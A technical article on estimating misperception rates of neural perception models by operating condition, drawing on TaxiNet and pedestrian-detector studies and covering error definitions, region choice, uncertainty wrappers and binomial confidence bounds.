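# Misperception rates by operating condition: how to estimate them and what they show about reliability

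## What a per-region misperception rate measures

A learned perception model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that uses raw sensor data to estimate something a machine must act on. In a car, it may use a camera image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. In an aircraft, it may estimate the aircraft's own position. Engineers train the network on examples with known answers instead of writing the rules themselves, then rely on it for images outside that set. Most of the estimates are roughly right, but some are badly wrong, often with nothing in the output to indicate the error.

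*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, a benchmark for automatic emergency braking. A network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from front-facing camera images, and a controller converts that estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command 20 times a second. The controller has no other information about the obstacle. If the network estimates 40 metres when the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car brakes late, however good the controller is.

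A misperception is an output that differs from the truth by more than a stated tolerance. A missed pedestrian is a misperception under any sensible tolerance, but whether a distance estimate that is two metres off counts as one depends on the tolerance the engineers set. The misperception rate is the probability that an output is a misperception. For most networks this rate varies considerably with the circumstances, so it is useful to measure it by region. A region is a defined subset of operating conditions or system states, such as "night and rain" or "obstacle 20 to 25 metres away".

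### TaxiNet

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental network for guiding aircraft on the ground, for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). A hand-coded controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype, not intended for deployment, and its error rates are far too high for real use. But it is a good running example because several research groups have had access to it and have published their raw counts.

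The most useful of those counts come from Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and sorted its heading estimates into bins for roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline), pointing left, and pointing right. An estimate counts as a misperception if it falls in a different bin from the true heading. Their results fit in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each possible output for each true state.

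| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 32.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 48.4% |

Each row of the table gives the error rate for one true heading. Of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, TaxiNet placed 91 in the "straight" bin, an error rate of 4.3%. When the aircraft pointed right, the network was wrong almost half the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position is the cause. Over the whole table, the network put 69.99% of the images in the correct bin, so its overall heading error rate is 30%.

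The pooled error rate of 30% is accurate but nearly useless, because it describes neither bright nor dark conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing images into a bright set and a dark set and scored each separately. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones, so the error rates were 8.75% and 46.13%, a more than fivefold difference. If the two sets together make up the 11,108 images, about 43% of them are bright. The 30% therefore depends as much on the mix of images in Boeing's collection as on the network. The same network would have had a lower pooled error rate on a collection with more bright images.

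The kind of error also changed with the light. Watson and colleagues print part of the confusion matrix for each condition, this time with position and heading combined. For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight, the network gave the correct answer for 964 bright images and a false left heading for 44. On dark images, it was correct 499 times and gave the false left heading 621 times. A persistent error to one side is worse for a controller than random scatter around the truth, some of which averages out.

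Light and dark are also fairly crude categories. Fremont and colleagues had put TaxiNet in a flight simulator and let it steer for 30 seconds at a time, over more than 4,000 runs with random weather, time of day and starting position. In 55.2% of the runs the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the centreline inside ten seconds and stayed there. Broken down by hour, nearly all runs succeeded in the late morning, while the system consistently failed in the early morning. Dim light explains that. It does not explain a second bad patch, at two to three in the afternoon under a cloudless sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture at that time, switched off shadows in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations went away. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs, every one succeeded, so the fault lay in perception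 and not in the steering. (These percentages count whole runs, not images, and come from a copy of the network that the researchers trained themselves. They cannot be set beside the 91.25% and 53.87%.)

### The regional rate and the overall rate

The regional rate is a conditional probability: the probability of a misperception given that the system is in a stated region. For region $r$,

$$p_r = P(\text{error} \mid r).$$

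Suppose the regions do not overlap and between them cover everything the system meets. Let $w_r$ be the share of use that falls in region $r$, so that the weights sum to one. The law of total probability then gives the overall rate:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_r w_r \, p_r.$$

For TaxiNet's two lighting conditions, the sum has two terms. At an airfield where 90% of taxiing takes place in bright light, the overall heading error rate would be 0.9 × 8.75% + 0.1 × 46.13%, or about 12.5%. The same network would have an overall rate of about 38.7% at an airfield with long winters, where 20% of taxiing takes place in bright light. The main practical reason to keep regional rates separate is that anyone who has them can work out the overall rate for a new place by changing the weights, while the regional rates can't be recovered from the overall rate alone.

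The list of weights is the operational profile, which records how often each region occurs in actual use. In the airfield example it is just the pair 0.9 and 0.1. Software reliability engineers introduced the idea in the 1980s so that their tests would resemble the way customers used a program. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) carries it over to classifiers in a finer-grained form. There the profile $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is a probability density over every possible input $x$, and the probability of misclassification per input is

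$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where $I(x)$ equals 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, make the integral manageable by cutting the input space into small cells and adding up the cells according to the profile.

The integral and the sum are the same quantity. Split the integral by region, and the weight of a region is the profile's total mass inside it, while the regional rate is

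$$p_r = \frac{1}{w_r}\int_{r} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx.$$

A regional rate also depends on the profile, because it is an average over the mix of inputs in the region. If the bright inputs are mostly from late mornings in the test set but mostly from cloudless afternoons at some airport, the bright rate will be different there, and reweighting bright against dark will not correct it. Using finer regions reduces the problem but leaves less data in each.

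The operational design domain (ODD) sets the outer boundary of the regions. *OpenODD*, a proposal for machine-readable ODDs from ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors, takes its definition from the driving-automation standard SAE J3016. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography, time of day and traffic. Fremont and colleagues sampled times between 6 am and 6 pm for their simulated runs. If Boeing had adopted those hours as TaxiNet's ODD, an aircraft taxiing at 7 pm would be outside it, and no rate from those runs would apply. ASAM warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain, the world the vehicle actually drives in, which will usually be different. Aviation uses these terms differently. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based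 Systems in Aviation* (2026), in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft guidance the system as a whole has an operational domain and its machine-learning part has a separate ODD.

An ODD specifies which operating conditions are included but not how often each occurs, so two operators can share an ODD and have very different operational profiles.

### From a count to a claim about the region

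The discussion so far has treated the rates as known. In practice, someone estimates a region's rate by collecting a finite number of images from it and dividing the number of errors by the number of images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that such estimates can be badly misleading, especially for combinations of true state and output that seldom occur in the data.

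An upper confidence bound quantifies that risk. It is calculated from the data by a procedure whose result falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, commonly 5%. For the 91 errors in 2,101 left-pointing images, the observed rate is 4.3% and the exact 95% upper bound is about 5.1%. With 2 errors in only 46 images, the observed rate would still be 4.3%, but the bound would be about 13%. The 5% limits how often the procedure gives too low a bound across repeated data sets. It is not the probability that the true rate in this case is above 5.1%. The bound is greater than zero even when the error count is zero, as it is for left-pointing images placed in the "right" bin.

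Such bounds assume that the images are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that an error on one image does not change the probability of an error on another. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption. A camera that records 20 images a second takes 100 during a five-second approach, all showing the same obstacle in the same light, and if the network misperceives the first, it will probably misperceive most of the rest. Those 100 images may carry hardly more information than one, so treating them as 100 independent trials gives a bound that is too low.

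Identically distributed means that every image comes from the same source, with the same mixture of conditions. The bound applies to later use only if that source also matches what the system will encounter. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions for the Boeing images and leave relaxing them to future work. Watson and colleagues build separate confusion matrices for bright and dark by running the network on a separate set of sensor readings for each condition. This makes the second assumption easier to believe, because the mixture has to stay fixed only within each condition. Using these matrices still requires assuming that lighting and the aircraft's binned state determine the probabilities of every output. The shadow that crossed the picture on clear afternoons is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for "bright".

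### Three questions about one number

People who quote an error rate for a region may be answering any of three questions, each of which needs quite different evidence.

In the test data, TaxiNet's heading estimate was wrong on 46.13% of dark images. This rate is one count divided by another, so it involves no statistical inference. Whether the count was sensible is still open to argument, because it depends on how far off an estimate must be to be an error and on who decided which images were dark.

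A claim about how large the misperception rate could be in a region, such as dark images, also covers images that nobody has collected. It therefore needs a confidence bound, which requires enough data and a defensible account of how independent the data are. This quickly becomes harder as the number of regions grows. Ten bands of distance, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 120 regions, and even a large test set may have only a handful of images, or none, in some of them.

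Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which use can differ from the test data, which correspond to the two factors in the total-probability formula. If engineers change the controller, the aircraft will spend its time in different states. This changes the weights but not the probability of each output in a given state. If the lens gets dirty or the airport repaints its markings, the regional rates themselves change. Rates measured state by state remain valid after the first kind of change but not the second. A confidence bound gives little protection against the second kind, because it accounts for random variation in the original sample, not for a change in what was sampled.

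Scarbro and Mangal widen their estimates into intervals partly to guard against such changes. But their safety guarantee holds only if the true rates in use lie inside those intervals, and test data alone cannot establish that.

Even when a misperception rate is correct and applies to the right conditions, estimating the probability of an accident from it requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the errors through the controller and the motion of the aircraft. Each estimate changes the steering, which changes the next image, and a single wrong estimate may be harmless even if six in a row are not. A 46% heading error rate therefore does not mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway on 46% of its trips.

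## Defining the error and drawing the regions

TaxiNet's 46% on dark images would have been different with other heading bins or another cutoff between bright and dark. Object detectors, the programs that find cars and pedestrians in a picture, require more of these choices before anyone can count errors, because a detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place.

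### What counts as an error

A detector outputs boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers score the detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, which varies between studies. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) uses 0.25 for pedestrians in camera images. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses 0.5 for cars in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

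Suppose a detector draws a pedestrian's box at the right size but half a box-width too far to the left. The predicted and true boxes share half a box and together cover one and a half, so the IoU is 0.33. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.25, but as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection at 0.5.

A confidence threshold then determines which boxes the car acts on. Gerber and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, so a miss rate applies to a detector only at a given threshold, and either error rate can look good if the other isn't reported. Patel and Jung set a limit on the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, so a system that rejected nearly everything would easily meet the limit. They therefore also report how many correct detections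 remain whenever the system meets it. Some thresholds met the limit in a new condition, but only by rejecting most of the correct detections.

For a position or distance estimate, a single tolerance rarely suits every case. Two metres is strict for an obstacle 50 metres away and very loose for one five metres away. A single tolerance also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although a car brakes late if it overestimates the distance and early if it underestimates it. Engineers can set a separate tolerance for each. Bins, like TaxiNet's, are a cruder kind of tolerance. An estimate that is 11 degrees off can still fall in the "straight" bin and count as correct, while one that is half a degree off counts as an error if it falls just across the bin's edge.

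Some errors also matter much more than others. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts annotated pedestrians into foreground, background and three kinds of occlusion (behind objects, behind other people, or both). It also lists values for a braking calculation: a speed $v$ of 8.33 metres a second (30 km/h), a processing time $t$ of 0.4 seconds and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3, which is a slippery road. In the ordinary stopping-distance formula, with $g$ for gravity, these give

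$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = 3.3 + 11.8 \approx 15.1 \text{ metres}.$$

The paper's list also includes an added distance of two metres, and the four metres between the car's rear axle and its front. If distances are measured from the rear axle, the car has to start reacting when the pedestrian is about 21 metres away. After a miss at 80 metres there is plenty of time for another look, but by 20 metres the car has already used up some of the margin. A miss rate that pools the two distances mostly reflects whichever is more common in the test set.

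### Frames, objects, tracks and encounters

The unit of observation is what one entry in the count stands for. It can be a frame, which is a single image or lidar scan, or an object in a frame, so that an image of three pedestrians counts three times. It can also be a track, which is one object that the software has followed over many frames, or an encounter, which is the whole approach to one pedestrian from first sight until the car has stopped or passed.

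Suppose a detector processes 20 encounters with one pedestrian each, lasting five seconds at 10 frames a second, for a total of 1,000 frames. It misses the pedestrian in ten frames. Those could be ten consecutive frames in one encounter, a full second, or one frame in each of ten encounters.

| What counts as an error | One pedestrian missed for ten frames in a row | Ten pedestrians missed for one frame each |
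|---|---|---|
| A missed frame | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| An encounter with any missed frame | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| An encounter with ten missed frames in a row | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| An encounter in which the detector never finds the pedestrian | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A one-second miss counts as ten errors in the first row and one error in each of the second and third. All of these rates are correct, but someone who reads "a 1% miss rate" without the unit cannot tell what was counted. Frames are plentiful and suit a model that simulates the car one frame at a time. Encounters are more directly related to injuries, but there are far fewer of them.

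The choice of unit can change a safety verdict. Patel and Jung used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, to test whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition also held in another, such as far distance instead of near or rain instead of clear weather. When they counted frames, they found that the system broke some of the limits at far distance and in rain. When they counted recorded sequences, neither dataset had enough units to establish that the system met or broke any limit. Patel and Jung regard the sequence as the right unit because frames from one recording are not independent. On that view, the frame counts gave firm verdicts by counting the same stretch of road many times, and the result for rain is undetermined.

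*Occlusion for Free* (2026), a study of partly hidden pedestrians in KITTI, reports the number of detections alongside the number of different people, which more papers should do. Its 26 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians between 5 and 10 metres show only ten different people.

The error rate can also depend on how errors are averaged, even after the unit is fixed. If one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, and another has a single detection, also wrong, their error rates are 10% and 100%, which average to 55%. Pooling the detections gives 2 errors in 11, or 18%. Patel and Jung use the frame average because their statistical method needs one value between 0 and 1 per unit. This average gives a frame with few detections as much weight as one with many.

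### Errors that last

Most systems pass detections to a tracker, which links them over time and keeps track of an object through short gaps. If the tracker runs at about ten frames per second and drops an object after five missed frames in a row, isolated misses don't affect braking decisions, but a pedestrian who goes undetected for a full second is missing from the tracker's output for about half of that second.

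It therefore makes sense to define some errors as sequences, either a run of at least $k$ missed frames or at least $k$ misses in any window of $n$ frames. The braking calculation gives a way to choose $k$. With the values above, if a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car can travel about 19 metres before it must react. At 8.33 metres a second, that takes just under 2.3 seconds, so at 10 frames a second the detector can miss the first 22 frames without using up the two-metre margin. If a pedestrian steps out at 25 metres, it can miss only four. A run of ten misses that would be only a nuisance at 40 metres could therefore lead to an injury at 25, so the error definition may have to change from region to region.

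The miss rate per frame does not determine the miss rate per sequence. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row would be one in ten billion. If instead the detector misses one pedestrian in ten from beginning to end and finds the rest every time, the miss rate per frame is still 10%, and so is the chance of missing ten frames in a row. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires recordings rather than a test set of shuffled single images.

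Combining frames can also lower the error rate. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) ran a traffic-sign classifier on series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. The classifier was wrong on 7.89% of single images. When they took a majority vote over all the images so far, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Part of the drop at the tenth image is due to the car being closer, which makes the sign bigger and easier to read. Readers need the voted rate to know how often the car acts on a wrong sign, and the single-image rate to judge the classifier itself.

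### Given a pedestrian, or given silence

What a rate measures depends on its denominator. For example, a detector might process 10,000 frames, 100 of which contain a pedestrian. It misses 10% of the pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of the empty frames.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No pedestrian | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
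| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of the 100 frames that contain one, so the chance of a miss when a pedestrian is present is 10%. Those same 10 frames are among the 9,811 in which the detector reports nothing, so the chance that a pedestrian is present when it reports nothing is about 0.1%.

The 10% is how often the detector will fail when somebody is in front of the car. It is the rate to use in a simulation, where the pedestrians' positions are known and the simulator has to determine whether the detector reports them. The 0.1% is for use on the road, where only the detector's output is available and the car's software has to account for how reliable an empty result is. It would be a serious mistake to offer 0.1% as evidence that the detector rarely misses people, since the figure is low almost entirely because the road is usually empty.

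That also makes it fragile. If $\pi$ is the share of frames with a pedestrian, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If the same detector is used at a busy crossing where 20% of frames contain a pedestrian, the share of its "no pedestrian" outputs that are wrong rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%, although $m$ and $f$ have not changed. The false alarm rate can likewise be calculated as a share of empty frames or as a share of alarms. In the table, 1% of empty frames produce an alarm, but 52% of alarms (99 of 189) are false.

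The previous section used the rows of TaxiNet's confusion matrix. Its columns show how often each output was wrong, and the result for "left" is also surprising. The network classified 4,360 images as "left", and in 2,350 of them, or 54%, the aircraft was not pointing left, even though the network put 95.7% of the truly left-pointing images in the correct bin.

### Measured differences between conditions

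In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving video. They tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. Performance fell in every adverse condition, by up to 62.90% at night.

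That figure is the relative loss in mean average precision, a score that combines misses and false detections over all confidence thresholds, so readers cannot use it to calculate the share of pedestrians missed at night. The clear images and the night images also come from different collections, so the loss includes any effect of different cameras, streets and annotators. Clear daytime images from ACDC would have helped to separate those effects from the effect of night. Some of the finer results also rest on very little data. Mahin and colleagues found that detection of buses was the most sensitive to the weather, but their fog images contain only 23 buses.

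On KITTI, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. Both groups come from the same dataset, so the main objection to the weather comparison does not apply here. Distance may still explain part of the ninefold gap, because the occluded pedestrians were farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2). Comparing miss rates within narrow bands of distance would show how much is due to occlusion alone.

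Miss rates also depend on a pedestrian's pose. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates across postures for several purpose-built pedestrian detectors. The miss rate rose significantly when any one joint, from the ankle to the shoulder, was hidden, and when the person stood with legs together rather than in a stride. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. People waiting at a kerb often stand with their legs together and may be about to step into the road, so a safety engineer would want a separate region for this pose, which a table of weather conditions would not include.

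### Ways to draw the regions

The most common way to get regions is to ask experts. Standards bodies publish taxonomies of driving conditions for this purpose, such as the British BSI PAS 1883 and the international ISO 34503. An engineer combines attributes from the list into regions such as rain at night or a dry motorway. The bright and dark sets of Watson and colleagues are a small example of this method. The method requires data sorted by condition and a domain expert to name the conditions. Its advantage is that everyone, including a regulator, can understand the regions.

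Drawing regions from a taxonomy fails when the taxonomy leaves out something the network is sensitive to. ASAM accepts, following the British standard, that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive, and asks only that a description be complete relative to the chosen list. It also asks for a sharp yes-or-no boundary for every attribute. Those boundaries come from people's idea of what rain or dusk is, and a network's errors may change at different points. The aircraft shadow that caused TaxiNet to make errors on clear afternoons fell inside "daylight, no cloud", which most experts would have rated the easiest region.

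For a numerical quantity such as distance or speed, the engineer can cut the range into bins. Equal-width bins, say every five metres, are easy to state and stay the same from one dataset to the next. But recordings rarely cover the whole range evenly, so the bins at the ends tend to be nearly empty. The ten heavily occluded people between 5 and 10 metres are a typical result. Equal-count bins avoid this by dividing the sorted data into groups of the same size, so that every rate is estimated from the same number of observations. However, they are very wide wherever data are scarce. If most recorded pedestrians are within 25 metres, the last bin may run from 25 to 80. The edges also move whenever someone adds data, and only by chance would one fall near a distance that matters, such as the 21 metres at which the car must react.

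#### Decision trees and uncertainty wrappers

A decision tree places the boundaries between regions according to where the errors occur. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) uses this idea in an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that surrounds a finished model and estimates the probability that each output is wrong. The wrapper treats the model as a black box. It needs a list of quality factors, which are things that can degrade the input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and a way to measure each one while the system is running. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a second network trained to recognise rain.

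To build the tree, engineers run the model on a set of labelled images and record the quality factors for each image and whether the output was correct. An algorithm then looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a group with error rate $p$. It is zero when the outputs are all right or all wrong, and highest when half are wrong.

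Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, so the impurity is 0.32. Splitting on rain gives 300 rainy images with 150 errors and 700 dry images with 50 errors. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.24. Splitting on backlight gives two halves with error rates of 22% and 18%, and their average impurity is 0.319, barely lower than before the split. The algorithm therefore splits on rain, then looks for the next question separately within the rainy and dry images. When it stops, the final groups, or leaves, are the regions.

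The tree's boundaries depend on where errors happened to fall in the training data, so error rates computed from the same data would exaggerate the differences between leaves. Engineers therefore run a fresh calibration set through the finished tree, remove leaves that contain too few calibration samples, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each remaining leaf.

Groß and colleagues did this for their traffic signs. Their public benchmark has 1,307 series of images but no record of the weather, so they added nine kinds of degradation by computer, including rain, haze, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They drew realistic combinations of these from German weather records and street locations. They limited the tree to a depth of eight questions, kept only leaves with at least 200 calibration images, and bounded each leaf's error rate at 99.9% confidence.

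Their version for time series adds four factors based on recent outputs instead of the weather: the length of the series so far, the share of outputs that agree with the majority vote, the number of different signs in the outputs, and a running total of the classifier's certainty. A case where all eight outputs are the same sign therefore falls in a different region from one where the outputs vary among three signs. With these factors, the wrapper could put 65.9% of cases in a leaf with an upper bound of 0.72%, although the majority vote was wrong in 5.57% of cases overall. This separation is very useful if the bounds hold, but the 200 images are a weak point. At ten images per series, they could come from as few as 20 approaches, which is far from 200 independent trials.

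Other versions make the region depend on the model's output. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes a wrapper for a blood cell classifier. The wrapper uses one tree for cells the classifier has labelled as the type in question and another for the rest. This conditions the error estimate on the output, which is what a user who has only the output needs.

A decision tree splits the data at fixed thresholds, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres can land in leaves with very different error rates, though nothing about the camera changes at 15 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried to smooth these jumps. They generated about two million data points in CARLA, a driving simulator, recorded the weather, distance and degree of occlusion, and ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on the images. They put all the images from each simulated sequence in either the calibration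 set or the evaluation set, so that near-copies could not appear in both. Then they compared a single tree with five smoother methods, such as averaging many trees (a random forest) or letting an image belong partly to each of two branches.

All five smoothed out the jump. The random forest had a slightly better overall Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 against 0.122. (The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better.) But one component of that score measures how far a method understates the error rate, and it was below one in a million for the single tree, about 0.06 for the random forest, and worse for the other four. The single tree looks like the better choice for safety purposes, even though its jump at 15 metres is awkward to explain, because the purpose of a bound is to avoid understating the risk.

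#### Small cells of input space

All these methods depend on someone naming the relevant factors. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the input space itself into small cells, so that images with similar pixel values share a cell. This requires a measure of similarity under which neighbouring images show the same thing, and a way to handle the huge number of cells. Even if each pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image is classed only as light or dark, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ cells, almost all of which will never contain a test image. In practice, engineers have to work with a compressed description of the image or borrow information from cells that do have data, so the result depends on how good the compression or borrowing is. The cells also don't correspond to conditions that an operator can recognise and avoid, such as fog.

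### What a region leaves out

A region's rate is an average over everything inside it, however an engineer draws the region. Suppose a detector's miss rate rises steadily from 2% at 20 metres to 18% at 30 metres. If the test pedestrians are spread evenly over that range, the regional rate is 10%, which is too low for every pedestrian beyond 25 metres. The regional rate alone puts almost no limit on how high the rate can be at the worst point. A region with a rate of 1% can contain a pocket, making up 1% of the region's use, where the model always fails.

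Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for automatic braking in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. A model that divides distance into bins treats the detector as equally reliable throughout each bin, but the real detector's reliability changes continuously with distance. A safety result based on the binned rates may therefore be too optimistic even if every rate is correct. They estimate how much the detector's behaviour changes inside each bin and widen that bin's interval to account for the change.

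Another limitation is that many useful regions are defined by the true state of the scene, which the car doesn't know. "Heavily occluded pedestrian, 20 to 25 metres away" works as a region for analysing a test set, where annotators have marked the pedestrian. On the road, the car can only tell that it is in this region if it has already detected the pedestrian, so a rule such as "slow down whenever the miss rate is above 10%" can't use the region's rate directly. Such a rule needs regions defined by things the car can observe, such as the time, a rain sensor's reading or its own position on a map.

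The detector's own output is only a partial substitute. Binning by estimated distance leaves out misses, which have no estimate. Patel and Jung assign detections to "near" or "far" by the detector's output because false alarms have no true distance. The occlusion score in *Occlusion for Free*, which comes from the disagreement between two ways of judging distance from a single image, also leaves out misses. Given one heavily occluded pedestrian and one visible one, the score ranks the occluded one higher about 91% of the time, but that figure covers only pedestrians the detector found. The 27% of largely occluded pedestrians that the detector missed, who are the most important to identify, have no detection to score.

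### Wrong and missing tags

Errors in the tags that assign data to regions distort the measured miss rates, especially for rare conditions. Suppose a test set has 9,800 clear images with a miss rate of 2% and 200 foggy images with a miss rate of 30%, and an automatic tagger is 98% accurate on each group. It tags 196 of the foggy images as fog, but it also tags 196 clear images as fog. The measured miss rate for fog is then the average of 30% and 2%, or 16%, about half the true value. The measured rate for clear images barely changes. More data tagged the same way would not help, because the estimate for fog would converge on 16%.

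Hand-checking a sample of the images tagged "fog" would expose the error quickly. The tagger's overall accuracy, which stays at 98% throughout, is much less useful.

Missing tags bias the regional error rates if the untagged images differ from the rest, and they probably do. An annotator is most likely to leave the weather blank when it is hard to tell, as with drizzle at dusk, and those images may well be hard for the detector too. Dropping them would then make the regional rates look better than they are. The simplest remedy is to keep "unknown" as its own region. Another is to calculate how far the missing tags could move the result. For example, 50 errors in 500 images tagged as rain give a rate of 10%. If another 100 images have no weather tag and the detector gets 40 of them wrong, the rate for rain could be as low as 8.9% (if only the 60 correct images were rainy) or as high as 16.7%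 (if only the 40 errors were).

Simulated or artificially degraded images avoid the problem, because whoever adds the rain knows exactly how much there is. Groß and colleagues got perfect tags this way, but they had to assume that a classifier reacts to artificial rain as it would to real rain.

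## Bounding the rate in one region

Once engineers have settled the region, the unit and what counts as an error, the test data for the region come down to two numbers: $n$ observations, of which $k$ are errors. The observed rate is $k/n$. To get from there to the true rate $p$, they need a model of how errors turn up in a sample, and nearly everyone uses the binomial. It treats each observation as a separate trial with error probability $p$, so the probability of exactly $k$ errors is

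$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Images in the region can vary in difficulty. The formula still holds, with $p$ as the region's average misperception rate, as long as each observation is drawn independently from the region's mix of images.

### Why the usual formula fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach the interval

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{n},$$

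which statisticians call the Wald interval. It replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, and it uses the observed rate to judge how far the observed rate might be off. Both shortcuts break down when errors are rare. With no errors the interval has zero width, so 20 clean images "prove" a rate of exactly zero just as well as 20,000 do. With one or two errors, the lower end of a 95% interval is negative, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out.

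An upper end that is too low is more dangerous than a negative lower end. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the "95%" interval is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. It drops because an interval based on exactly one error ends just above 0.5% with 591 images and just below 0.5% with 592. About 15% of data sets of this size have exactly one error, and with 592 images the interval misses the true rate in all of them.

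Textbooks usually warn against using the interval unless the expected number of errors is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because under the "at least 5" rule the worst-case coverage is no better than 87.5%, even for very large samples.

### Three better intervals

The Clopper-Pearson method works directly with the binomial distribution. Its upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

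$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i} (1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

$\alpha$ is 0.05 for a one-sided 95% upper bound and 0.025 at each end of a two-sided 95% interval. Statistics packages compute $p_U$ as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

Whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of repetitions. This is because the bound is too low only when $k$ is so small that, at the true rate, the probability of a count of $k$ or lower is less than $\alpha$.

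The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but drops the other shortcut. For each candidate rate $p$, it uses the spread that $p$ itself would produce, and it keeps every candidate that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but below that for some true rates.

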